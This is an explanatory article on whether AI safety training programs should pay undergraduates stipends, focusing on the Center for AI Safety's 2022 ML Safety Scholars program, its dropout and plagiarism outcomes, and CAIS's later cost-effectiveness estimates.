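# Paying stipends to undergraduates who train in AI safety: ML Safety Scholars and similar programs

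## Why AI safety programs began paying students, and the objections of 2022

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Newcomers often enter the field through an upskilling program, a course or fellowship that teaches the skills needed to work in it. Some of these programs pay a stipend, a fixed sum that supports someone while they study or train, rather than a wage for work delivered. In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, ran a remote program called ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), which paid undergraduates up to $4,500 each to study machine learning and AI safety close to full-time. Supporters of such stipends say they let in students who cannot afford an unpaid summer, while critics say they attract people who want the money and cloud everyone else's judgement.

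The argument over paying students began before MLSS tested the idea. It started within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with given resources. EA donors paid for much of the early training in AI safety, and in 2021 and 2022 they suddenly had much more to spend.

### The funding boom

In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the effective altruism movement's first organisations, worked from the basement of an Oxford estate agent's and paid starting salaries of £15,000 a year. By early 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy could expect about $14 billion from the couple who fund it, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX would collapse that November, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give away nearly all of it. His Future Fund hoped to give out between $100 million and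 $1 billion in 2022. Leading figures in the movement concluded that good projects, and people to run them, were now scarcer than money, and that recruitment would repay its cost many times over.

Students quickly noticed the spending. *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) described campus groups that bought weekly restaurant dinners to get people talking, all-expenses-paid retreats, and free flights to conferences around the world. The Atlas Fellowship offered high-school students $50,000 scholarships with no strings attached. On the EA Forum, the movement's message board, people talked about 21-year-olds with six- or seven-figure grants.

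The University of Pennsylvania's EA group ran a smaller program that many people found stranger. It reportedly paid $500 to each member of its introductory fellowship, a reading group in which three to five participants and a facilitator met for an hour a week for eight weeks. That is about $62 per hour of discussion, though the readings took time too.

### The case for paying a reading group

*We should be paying Intro Fellows*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that every group should do what Penn did. Its author was running such a program and disclosed that failing to get stipend money from the Centre for Effective Altruism was a motive for the post.

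The main argument for stipends was access. Students who have to earn money may never consider an eight-week commitment, and seeing the word "stipend" in the advertisement gives them a reason to reconsider. The author also expected more people to finish if the money depended on finishing. Financial incentives do not generally raise college completion rates, but the author guessed that they would work better for a program of a few weeks than for a degree. The name "fellowship" was another reason to pay. Fellowships elsewhere come with money, as the Fulbright does, and the author had nearly turned down Stanford's version because an unfunded fellowship seemed so odd.

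On cost, the post cited a survey in which EA organisations put the median value of their most recent hire at $77,000 to $307,000 a year. At the bottom of that range, one extra hire would be worth about 300 stipends of $250. But that hire might have happened without the stipends. A commenter who organised the group at Georgia Tech thought the most committed people, who were the likely hires, would probably have joined anyway.

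The same commenter also doubted the access argument, saying that no stipend a group could afford to give everyone would let students cut back much on outside work. The commenter thought it made more sense to offer help to those who needed it, with a very easy application. This objection seems right for a program that takes an hour a week plus reading, but it is much weaker for a full-time summer program, where the stipend replaces the pay from a summer job.

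Others objected to paying participants for finishing. An organiser at Penn who had seen the payments in use said that a common way for these groups to fail is to have one engaged participant and three to five who plainly are not. After two or three weeks, the organiser would have liked to tell the bored participants they could stop coming. Paying for completion keeps them there, and they make the discussion duller for the engaged one. At $500, this worried the organiser more than people signing up for the money did. The worry about people joining for the money would grow at around $5,000, and MLSS would soon be offering $4,500.

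Paying students also looked odd, because no other student group paid people to learn about its cause and EA was supposed to care about spending money well. One commenter imagined applicants asking whether EA was a cult, but conceded that cults usually take money from their members. Penn's facilitators did get such questions, and found that they led to good conversations about why donors valued careers in AI safety or biosecurity. Commenters still urged other groups to wait for Penn's promised write-up before copying its approach. On 18 January 2023, *We should be paying Intro Fellows* was edited to reverse its thesis, partly because of the comments.

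### Three different objections

In April and May 2022 the dispute spread from reading groups to EA spending in general. Critics made three complaints, which are often treated as one and which returned in 2025 and 2026 as paid fellowships multiplied. The first is about sincere people whose judgement suffers, the second is about people who fake their interest, and the third is about the effect on a movement once such pretenders are established in it.

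Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, but worried about how it would affect sincere people's reasoning. A first-year student might read a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to EA, and get curious. The student then learns that anyone who builds a campus group for longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority, will get a salary, flights and whatever else the group could use. That student may not look hard for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who were unconvinced by it but pursued the funding anyway, and had heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, whether to pretend to believe in it for a free trip. Research on motivated reasoning suggests that people are very good at finding arguments for whatever suits them. Such errors are hard to catch in longtermist work because there is so little feedback on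 whether it is succeeding.

The mechanism is plausible, but it is strongest when people are paid to promote the view. A student on a machine learning course receives the stipend whatever they conclude about extinction, so any pressure to agree comes mostly from the hope of another grant. Rosenfeld's suggested remedies include telling recipients plainly that the money does not depend on agreement, which fits this case.

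Rosenfeld also worried about how the spending looked. Friends asked whether transatlantic flights to a conference were a good use of charitable money, and complaints about spending, some from committed members, had begun to outnumber the usual objections to EA's ideas. This is a selection effect, meaning that the terms of the offer change who applies or stays, and here people with scruples about money leave.

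Several replies to Rosenfeld argued that the effect could be the opposite. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, recalled that EA's reluctance to pay for retreats and salaries had once made its members seem less serious to him, as if they were acting out altruism without doing the calculations. Ben West had found, when hiring, that many more candidates asked why the salary was not far above market rates, if the work mattered so much, than asked why it was so high. Ryan Carey pointed out that a frugal movement fills up with frugal people, who then underestimate how many outsiders feel differently. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal.

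Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave the most useful reply. He argued that frugality had helped members judge whom to trust, because living cheaply is hard to put up with for someone who is only pretending to care about the cause. Free dinners removed that signal. Todd only partly regretted this, because frugality had also filtered out people from low-income backgrounds, people with dependents, and people who wanted an ordinary middle-class life and went to a technology company instead. He wanted other signals that are hard to fake, such as giving away 10% of one's income, though few of them suit a 19-year-old with no income.

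Some critics warned that the money was attracting fakers. They said that EA grants had become known as easy money for anyone who would pretend to care about the right problem, and that applicants were swapping ways to game the admissions process on Discord servers. A $50,000 scholarship for teenagers was an obvious target. When forum readers asked for evidence, the critics admitted that it was hearsay and that the behaviour was not yet common. They also thought that making safer grants, testing applicants' loyalty to EA, or refusing to fund young people would each do more damage than the fakers.

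The last complaint was that opportunists would make up a growing share of EA, approaching 100% unless somebody intervened. If they took only half of EA's money, the movement would still do half as much good, which is bearable when the best projects are many times better than the average one. The argument for why their share would keep growing was that opportunists rise because they put all their effort into getting money and influence, while sincere people put theirs into the work. Opportunists then favour colleagues who will not expose them and control what their superiors hear, and sincere people become miserable and leave. This model came from large companies, and the evidence that the process had begun in EA was thin. It consisted of some second-hand remarks, a grantee who admitted to a weak case by the donor's own standards, and one organisation that the community had already thrown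 out.

Commenters answered that a first grant might be easy to get but a second required results, and that many committed applicants got nothing. The Future Fund had turned down more than 95% of the proposals in its open call, though a high rejection rate doesn't show that it funded the right ones. One commenter worried less about outright frauds than about the best self-promoter among ten sincere people ending up with the most influence. This complaint concerns grantmakers and heads of organisations, since a student with a summer stipend controls neither a budget nor anyone's access to information.

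### What happens to applicants when the pay goes up

To test whether money attracts the wrong people to public-service jobs, economists have randomised what applicants are told before they apply.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a Mexican government program that in 2011 recruited 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The program advertised a wage of 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and motivation.

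The higher-wage sites attracted abler applicants, who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation, although the critics' argument implies they should score lower. These sites had 26% more applicants each, but that difference could be due to chance. Their applicants were about 10 percentage points less likely to report having done charity work in the past year, and about equally likely to report having volunteered. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the evidence for the drop in charity work was slightly stronger than the evidence for the rise in motivation scores. The study is therefore good evidence that higher pay attracts abler applicants, and weaker evidence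 that it does so without attracting less motivated ones.

Dal Bó and colleagues also offer a model that explains why the answer could differ from place to place. A person takes the public job if

*w* + *π* ≥ *v* + *ε*

where *w* is the wage, *π* is the value the person puts on public service, *v* is what he or she could expect to earn elsewhere, and *ε* is luck in the outside job market. Suppose *π* and *v* are unrelated in the population. A higher wage then brings in people who would not have come for the mission, and average motivation falls. Now suppose that people with better prospects also care more, and that *v* climbs faster than *π*. The most motivated people are then the ones whom a low wage keeps out, and a raise improves the pool on both counts. Nobody in the debate of 2022 had an estimate of how the two go together among students with an interest in AI safety.

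An experiment in Uganda supported the critics. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, worked with the large development organisation BRAC, which was recruiting women from its microfinance groups as part-time community health promoters. The job combines household health visits with selling soap, medicines and other goods for a small profit. Candidates all saw leaflets for the same job, but the leaflets quoted different points in its wide range of earnings: "up to" 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), "up to" 30,000, or "at least" 7,000 (about $2).

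The top figure attracted more applicants, around three per vacancy compared with two for the lowest. It also changed which women applied, according to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. Women who had volunteered in health before became less likely to apply, while those who never had became more likely. In a separate group that only answered questions about the leaflets, women who saw the top figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think the job was more about earning money than helping the community, up from about 40%. Deserranno's interpretation is that candidates who knew little about a new position took the high pay as a sign of what kind of job it was.

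Among the recruits, the women who had seen the top figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit after two years, and they had carried out fewer of the pre- and postnatal checks central to the job. Some may have quit out of disappointment, since a woman promised up to 200,000 shillings could easily earn far less. BRAC changed its recruitment in response, and now stresses volunteering and plays down the incentives.

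*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that varied career prospects but not pay. In 2010 the government was hiring health workers for remote communities in 48 districts. Posters in half of the districts invited people to "gain skills and boost your career", and posters in the other half asked whether they wanted to serve their community. Neither version mentioned a wage. Among the 1,585 people who came to interview, those from the districts with career posters had better school exam scores (24.8 against 23.3). They scored lower on a measure of prosociality, or how much they cared about their community (2.34 against 2.51), but chance could account for that gap.

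The gap in prosociality appeared among the weaker applicants but not among the strongest, although the estimates at each rank are imprecise. The paper's explanation is that very able people have good alternatives, so they apply for a rural health post only if they care about the work. Local panels had more than seven applications for each post and hired mostly on ability. Their recruits in the career districts were more able than those elsewhere and just as prosocial. These recruits made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children under five in their areas was 25% lower.

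The Ugandan result seems less at odds with the other two once the differences in pay and screening are considered. The highest figure on the Ugandan leaflets was nearly 30 times the lowest, while the Mexican wages differed by a third, and BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy to choose from. Offering a large sum is risky when the role is unfamiliar and there is little screening. Penn's reading group offered an unfamiliar role, and $500 was a lot for eight hours of discussion. A selective summer program that pays about as much as a summer job is closer to the Zambian case.

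It is uncertain how far these results apply to students. None of the experiments compared a stipend with no payment. More than half of the Zambians qualified to apply had no paid work, and only 14% of the Mexican applicants were employed, while a good computer science student may be choosing between an unpaid course and a well-paid internship. A stipend could therefore matter more for ability than the wage did in Mexico. The effect on motivation is harder to predict. A health worker's employer can count household visits within months, but a course on AI safety achieves its aim only if students later choose to work in the field, and a stipend cannot oblige them to. A student who fakes an interest also does less harm than a bad health worker. Such a student takes one stipend and a place that someone else could have had, makes the discussion worse if the course has a discussion group, and then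 leaves.

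## The ML Safety Scholars program in the summer of 2022

CAIS's program became public on 4 May 2022, during that argument, with the EA Forum post *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022). The post invited undergraduates to spend nine weeks of their summer on a remote course in machine learning (ML), the branch of computing in which software learns from data. TW123 is Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, and Dan H is Dan Hendrycks.

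### The offer

The course began with two weeks of basic ML, using lectures and exercises from MIT. The next three weeks covered deep learning, the kind of ML that uses many-layered neural networks, with material mostly from the University of Michigan. Then came three weeks on ML safety, using material Hendrycks had written. This part covered how to keep a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or designed to make it fail, how to detect when it is misbehaving, and how to give it the right goals. The last week was for a project. Each week covered about three weeks' worth of university lectures, so the organisers expected it to take 30 to 40 hours. The program ended up running for ten weeks.

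Applicants needed differential calculus, programming, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics, but no ML. Students who finished would receive $4,500. A day after the announcement, the organisers added that anyone with a conflict in the last week could skip the project and receive $4,000. According to the online curriculum, every stipend included another $4 to rent a documentary in week one.

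The money came from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, through a scheme called regranting. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars and let them propose grants. It screened the proposals mainly for possible harm and usually approved them within 72 hours. The FTX Future Fund (2022) listed up to $490,000 for MLSS in its June update, to teach up to 100 students. A hundred full stipends would have used $450,000, so nearly all of the grant was for the students.

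Fast funding let the organisers set up the program quickly. Woodside told a commenter that they had noticed the need for it only a few weeks earlier. Applications closed on 31 May for a course that began on 20 June, and many students had already made other plans by the time they heard of it. Woodside saw some advantage in the late date because it suited people who had failed to get other positions for lack of ML experience. Most students with a well-paid internship would have accepted it by May, so the stipend was probably an alternative to casual summer work or no job at all.

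### Why pay people to take free courses?

All the lectures were free online, or soon would be. In his report on the program, published on 1 November 2022, Woodside acknowledged that anyone could study them alone, and that people who needed money to do so could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that makes grants to individuals. MLSS therefore had to offer more than lectures and funding.

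The program mainly offered structure. Teaching assistants graded the assignments and held 16 office hours a week, spread across time zones. Students had a shared Slack workspace, people to work alongside, weekly readings to discuss, and talks by researchers. They also got a CV entry that looked better than "self-study". One graduate wrote that it is hard to stay motivated when there is so much material on AI and learning it brings little reward. The graduate added that the incentives helped most with tedious tasks such as summarising papers.

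The stipend was part of this structure. Woodside thought that many students find applying for an individual grant intimidating, and that funders are wary of applicants with no track record, whose progress they may never check. At MLSS, a single application covered everything, and only students who had handed in passing work were paid. These terms were much stricter than those at Penn, where an organiser had complained that bored participants would not leave.

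The same complaint did come up about the weekly discussion sections, which students had to attend. There were too few teaching assistants to lead small groups, so the assistants moved between online breakout rooms. Some students reported that the others in their room kept their cameras off and that there was nobody to talk to. Woodside blamed the lack of facilitators and said he would not hold such sections without them again. Requiring attendance from students who were waiting to be paid probably made the problem worse.

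Woodside said the stipend of $500 a week was similar to what undergraduates often get for summer research, and to what the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, had been paying. He also wanted to keep it fairly low because a generous stipend might tempt students who could already do research to take a beginners' course instead. A student who worked the advertised hours earned between $12.50 and $16.67 an hour, far below Penn's rate for an hour of discussion.

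### Who finished and who left

More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100 of them. Of those, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out, about 40%.

Dropouts could give more than one reason for leaving. Thirteen mentioned personal, family or health problems, and twelve wanted to spend their time on other things. Eight found the material harder or slower than they had expected, and eight had plagiarised. Four never handed in the first assignment or replied to messages, three had work or school commitments, two had misunderstood what the staff expected of them, and six gave no particular reason.

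Woodside thought that clearer warnings would have prevented much of this. Every applicant had ticked a box confirming they had 30 to 40 hours a week free, but many later told him they had assumed the figure was an exaggeration. The course did take some students less time than that: only 47% of graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week on it, and 22% reported 20 hours or less. The organisers also reduced the workload during the program by cancelling one assignment, making another optional, and letting students graduate without passing two of the rest. Without that last change, about six of the 63 graduates would probably not have finished in time.

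Women were much more likely to leave. Woodside reports that their odds of dropping out (the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying) were 5.5 times men's, with an 80% confidence interval from 2.6 to 12. This estimate adjusts for other information in the application, such as earlier courses in mathematics and ML. The more usual 95% interval would run from roughly 1.7 to 18, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Woodside's percentages for each reason are consistent with a class that had about 30 women, 12 of whom graduated. That would mean around 60% of the women left, compared with around 30% of everyone else, which gives an odds ratio of a little over 3 without adjusting for the other information. The staff had to guess students' gender for this analysis because not everyone had stated it.

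Nothing else they tested predicted who would leave, including whether a student had taken an ML course before. Women more often left for personal, family or health reasons (20% of all the women, against 9% of the men) or to spend their time on other things (13% against 8%). The staff also caught a larger share of the women plagiarising (17% against 5%), though this was only five of the 30 women.

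Part of Woodside's explanation is the extension policy, which officially allowed extra time only for something like a health problem. In practice he granted nearly every request, including those the policy did not cover. This favoured students who asked anyway, and he suspected that some of the others dropped out because they thought he would refuse. He wrote that he should have spent more time following up with students who were behind, especially women. The stipend did not help these students, because under the terms announced in May it was paid only on completion. A student who lost three weeks to a family illness in July could fail to finish the course and receive no money.

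### What graduates said about the money

Every graduate filled in an anonymous survey at the end. Most said they would not have done MLSS without the stipend. Five said the stipend was their main motive, while nearly all said they were interested in learning about ML safety. Most (78%) thought the stipend was about the right amount. Woodside concluded that he might pay slightly more another time, but probably not much more.

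He called the five people who came mainly for the money "a small price to pay" for more than 30 motivated graduates who could not otherwise have taken part. All five finished the course, while 41 other students did not.

### The cheating

The staff suspected 19 students of plagiarising assignments, nearly one in five of those admitted. Woodside was surprised, and acknowledged naively assuming that people involved in EA would not do this. Most of the class had some background in EA, and the few who had none were not significantly more likely to cheat. This is weak evidence against treating involvement in EA as a test of character.

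At least two of the 19 seem to have been the opportunists critics had warned about that spring. They apparently enrolled intending to plagiarise every assignment and had no interest in the content. CAIS expelled them and paid them nothing. Woodside presumed they would not have come without the stipend, and thought the money had probably increased plagiarism among the rest as well.

Woodside gave other explanations for the cheating besides the stipend. Students who were struggling with the assignments cheated more. The deadlines made this worse because each week's work was due on the Monday a full week after that week ended. Students put off starting, and then had several difficult assignments due on the same day. A student who was behind and believed that no extension was possible could ask for one anyway, drop out or copy. The program also started without a detailed plagiarism policy, and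 one student did not seem to know what counts as plagiarism in a programming assignment. For another year, Woodside proposed a written policy, sterner warnings, and late days that students could use for any reason.

These explanations are plausible, and they would also apply to an unpaid university course. But they are convenient for someone defending the stipend, and it is impossible to tell how many of the 19 suspects each one accounts for. A cheat on this program had to fool a grader every week before being paid. Eight of the people who left had plagiarised, so as many as eleven of the suspects may have graduated.

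### Does the verdict hold?

Woodside thought the benefit of attracting students with the stipend easily outweighed the harm from plagiarism. The plagiarism is fairly well documented because the staff saw everyone's work. The evidence for the benefit is much weaker because it comes from the survey.

Only graduates answered the survey, which Woodside says biases the ratings of the program upwards. Five is also an undercount of the people who came for the money, since it excludes the two who were expelled and anyone with similar motives who gave up. The 78% who were happy with the amount had all known what it was when they applied. The omission of dropouts matters less for the main question. A student who joined because of the stipend and then left was not much of a gain, so leaving out the dropouts does not inflate the count of 30.

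Students also had to complete the survey before they could be paid. To keep the answers anonymous, staff had each student confirm on a separate, named form that they had completed it. The response rate was 100%, so the survey did not miss the less enthusiastic graduates, but students were judging the importance of a payment they were still waiting for. Anonymity removes most of the reason to flatter the organisers, but it can still be awkward to admit, even to oneself, that the money was the main attraction.

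A bigger weakness is that the question was hypothetical. Students had to imagine a summer in which MLSS did not pay, and people are not very good at this. MATS, which places aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, asked its alumni a similar question and got a similar answer, with 30% saying they would have been willing to take part without a stipend. It is reassuring that both figures imply that most participants needed some pay, but both are guesses by people who had been paid.

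Woodside also counted students who said they *would* not have done the program without the stipend as students who *could* not have. A student who could afford to study unpaid for 35 hours a week might still turn the program down to travel or take a slightly better job. The argument that stipends let in poorer students depends on there being students who could not have taken part without one.

The program had no unpaid group that could settle these questions. CAIS could have offered some applicants a place without pay, or given some the full stipend and others half. A cheaper option would have been to keep in touch with some of the roughly 350 people it turned away, who could still study the public course materials. One of them commented that they still wanted to learn the content and asked where to find it, and Woodside sent them the curriculum. It would have been very useful to know how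 many rejected applicants worked through it alone.

Even so, his conclusion is probably right about the narrow trade-off. If 30 graduates depended on the stipend, the payments to all 63, at most $283,500, come to about $9,450 for each of the 30. If half of the 30 would have come anyway, the figure is about $18,900. Fakers hardly affect it, because those who were caught received no money and took up only staff time and a place in the class. The trade-off depends much more on how many of the 30 would really have stayed away without the stipend, and on what they did afterwards.

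### Access for whom?

About 90% of the graduates had had some contact with EA or AI safety before they applied. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had finished a reading group on it. Nearly half had taken an online ML course, and 26% had done ML in a job. This is unsurprising, since the program was advertised on the EA Forum, on the related forum LessWrong, and to EA groups and courses. The stipend may have let these students study AI safety in more depth or more quickly, but it introduced few people to the subject.

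It is not known whether the program admitted students who were short of money. The application form (ML Safety Scholars, 2022) had questions about grades, mathematics, earlier reading on AI safety and involvement in effective altruism, but none about income or financial need, and Woodside published no figures on either. Georgia Tech, Berkeley, Stanford and Yale supplied 17 of the 63 graduates, but others came from Louisiana State, Oxford Brookes, Zagreb and the Institut Teknologi Bandung in Indonesia. About half were in the United States. The stipend was the same everywhere, so it would have bought much more in Bandung than in Palo Alto. It may have made the most difference to students outside rich countries, but this is a guess that a single survey question could have tested.

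The survey is similarly limited in what it shows about students' judgement. Forty-four graduates said that MLSS had made them think AI safety a more important problem, and one said less important. They may have changed their minds because the arguments are good, because the course presented only one side, or because people warm to a view when its supporters pay them. For the discussion questions, students regularly had to pick out the strongest criticism of what they had read. But Woodside thought the course had too few counterarguments, and said he would now add those that Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had recently collected against the case for catastrophic risk.

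He planned to survey the graduates in the spring of 2023 about what they were doing, and called this survey "the real test" of the program. No results appear to have been published. CAIS had discontinued MLSS by July 2023, when it estimated the program's value in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. The estimate relied on surveys of practitioners and the judgement of CAIS staff.

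## What the program was judged to be worth, and what replaced it in 2022 and 2023

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) changed what it offered students within weeks of the end of MLSS, long before it could know what the graduates would go on to do. On 13 September 2022 it announced Introduction to ML Safety, a part-time course it described as an abridged version of the summer program.

### A shorter course and a scholarship

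The new course covered only the ML safety part of MLSS. It ran for eight weeks that autumn and took at least five hours a week, with recorded lectures, readings, written assignments and an hour of discussion. Applicants had to know deep learning already, which MLSS had spent three weeks teaching, but they did not have to be students. Those who finished received $1,000.

The stipend works out to $25 an hour over 40 hours, well above the rate at MLSS. But students can fit a course of five hours a week around a job, so the stipend replaced little or no lost income, and the reasons for paying it are closer to the reasons for paying Penn's reading group. CAIS said it was paying people to remove financial barriers, but for what it called logistical reasons it could pay only those eligible to work in the United States. Everyone else had to take the course unpaid. About half of the MLSS graduates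 had lived outside the country. The students for whom the $4,500 from MLSS may have mattered most would probably have received no stipend from the program that replaced it.

Because of this restriction, paid and unpaid participants took the same course, which had never happened in MLSS. Comparing the two groups' completion rates would have been a rough test of the stipend's effect, since the groups also lived in different places, but a better test than asking people what they would have done without pay.

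The Center for AI Safety addressed one of the complaints about MLSS by offering discussion facilitators about $30 an hour and requiring them to have a strong background in both deep learning and AI safety. When it ran the course again in the summer of 2023, it cut the stipend to $500 and raised the expected workload to five to ten hours a week.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also began funding students who find their own mentor for ML safety research. Its *CAIS Field Building* page lists a $2,000 scholarship for undergraduates and master's students who do so. In effect, the mentors do part of the screening, because few researchers will agree to supervise a student who seems uninterested. But the scholarship does not help students who know nobody in the field and cannot find a mentor.

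### FTX's collapse and the end of MLSS

On 1 November 2022, Woodside still expected to improve on the program in "the next MLSS" (*ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*). Nine days later, the staff of the Future Fund, which had funded the first MLSS, resigned. In an open letter, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, some university researchers were left without promised money, and others tried to return grants before a court could order them to.

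The MLSS students seem to have escaped this, since Woodside's report described their stipends in the past tense, but CAIS did not escape entirely. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX told the bankruptcy court that it had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, and asked for a subpoena to find out more about the payments. The MLSS grant of up to $490,000 could have been only a small part of that.

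On 1 May 2023 a reader asked, under the original announcement by TW123 and colleagues, whether the program would run that year. Woodside replied that it would not, and gave no reason. He pointed another reader to the smaller course and suggested that people without the background could first take one of the many online ML courses on their own, although MLSS had existed largely because students find it hard to study that way.

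Losing its funder is an obvious explanation for the end of MLSS, but CAIS has not publicly confirmed it. The shorter course was already running when FTX failed, so the collapse cannot explain why CAIS created it. By July 2023 CAIS was describing the shorter course as the successor to MLSS and expected it to do more good per dollar. The lost funding and this expectation may both have contributed to the end of MLSS.

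### How CAIS counted the benefit

The judgement appeared on 10 July 2023 in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which puts a number on MLSS and three other programs. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the ML research community, who is at peak productivity and stays in AI. The scientist must also be working on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Work that falls short on one of these counts earns a fraction of a QARY, and work on a more relevant topic, or by an abler researcher, earns more. Over a career,

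QARYs per participant = *s* × *a* × ∫ *h* · *r* · *p* · *d* · *k* d*t*

where *s* is how much an hour from this type of researcher is worth compared with an hour from a research scientist, and *a* is ability. Inside the integral, which covers the 60 years after the program starts, are the hours worked (*h*), the relevance of the topic (*r*), productivity (*p*), the discount for later work (*d*) and the probability of still being in AI (*k*). The benefit of a program is the total with it minus the total without it.

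The post starts with a hypothetical program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each graduates in two years, has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and works until year 60. The example assumes that they have average ability, always work at their peak, and never leave AI, and that later work counts as much as work done today. The program leads them to study adversarial robustness instead of something to which CAIS gives no weight. Each student is therefore worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Ten students are worth 11.6, and dividing by the cost in millions (0.2) gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

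CAIS then replaced these simple assumptions, one group at a time, with its estimates for actual programs: the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students (budget $9 million), a composite of the well-funded AI safety groups at top universities ($350,000), and CAIS's own $2,000 scholarship (total budget $50,000). The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each step.

| Estimates added | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Scholarship |
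|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chances of a research career | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, discount for time | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

For MLSS, the first step uses a budget of $330,000 and gives a benefit of 64 QARYs. At 1.16 QARYs per student, that implies about 55 students at $6,000 each.

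The second step replaces the flat 2% with estimates of how likely students are to pursue ML safety seriously, enter a top PhD program and get a job at a leading institution. It also counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. This raises the figure for MLSS from 190 to 270.

In the third step, CAIS rated the research ability of MLSS students slightly below average, at 0.9. The score still rises to 1,000, because CAIS considers some topics far more relevant than adversarial robustness. For example, it gives ten times as much weight to research on trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden inside a neural network.

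The last step cuts the score by a factor of about 50, to 19. Much of this comes from treating research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. That discount alone lowers the score for the 58 working years in the simple example from 58 to 2.9. CAIS applied it because new research fields tend to grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have more influence on where the field goes. It considered a discount as high as 30% plausible. Others believe that the most useful safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts, so they would discount later work less or even prefer it.

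The final estimate for MLSS is 6.4 QARYs. That is about 0.12 per student, or six weeks of an average scientist's time. For comparison, CAIS estimated that paying an unusually talented PhD student to work on trojans for five years would yield 35 QARYs per $1 million, and paying a similarly talented scientist for one year would yield 170.

### Why MLSS scored so low

CAIS's explanation is that MLSS did little to change how relevant its students' later research would be. The model's third step, which accounts for relevance, multiplied the score for MLSS by less than four and the other three scores by between six and nine. Woodside's survey makes this explanation plausible, since most graduates already knew something about AI safety when they applied, and many would presumably have gone on to study it anyway. Some graduates told Woodside that the program had made them less keen on safety research.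 He thought this was not necessarily bad, as they had joined partly to find out whether it suited them, but it counts as a loss in QARYs.

Relevance explains only part of why the scholarship scored about 18 times as high as MLSS. The scholarship's lower cost per student accounts for a factor of nearly three, the career estimates for a little over three, and ability and relevance together for slightly less than two. If MLSS had matched the scholarship on ability and relevance, its score would have risen only to about 35.

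The career estimates are higher for the scholarship because its holders already have a mentor and a project, while an MLSS student might never have trained a neural network. But a student with a mentor may do the research even without the $2,000. The model is supposed to subtract what would have happened anyway, so the score of 340 depends heavily on how much difference CAIS thought the money made.

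QARYs also count only technical research. One success quoted in the survey was an MLSS graduate's plan for an ML safety reading group at their university. In this model, such a group has value only if its members become researchers, and a graduate's move into AI policy has no value.

### Where the inputs came from

In the post, CAIS warns that its assumptions are first-pass guesses. It took most of them from outside practitioners, who had thought about them only briefly, and then adjusted them for consistency and to reflect disagreements between the practitioners and its own staff. It sometimes changed the definition of a quantity after the practitioners had given their answers. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to check their program's figures, so CAIS tried to lean towards optimism when it was very unsure about outside programs. Atlas was also about to reduce its payments to participants,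 which would have improved its score. CAIS said it wanted to use the models to inform its decisions, but not to settle them.

CAIS was also evaluating programs it had run itself, including both MLSS and the scholarship, and its views on which topics matter went into the scores. Simple favouritism does not explain the results, because CAIS gave one of its own programs a poor score. But it had already ended that program, and it still offered the one it rated best. The post has no estimate for Introduction to ML Safety, though CAIS expected it to do better than MLSS.

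One commenter asked how CAIS had estimated differences in ability, and which important inputs came from evidence such as feedback surveys and which from its staff's views. This matters for MLSS because CAIS evaluated every program as if it had not yet happened. It used what it had learned from running MLSS to choose the inputs, but the 6.4 QARYs are a forecast, and nobody counted the research that graduates did.

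Another reader was puzzled that funding one scientist for one year could produce 84 QARYs. The answer was that CAIS had assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant, and then applied a slight discount. A third reader searched the published code for the tenfold ability, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where the ten came from.

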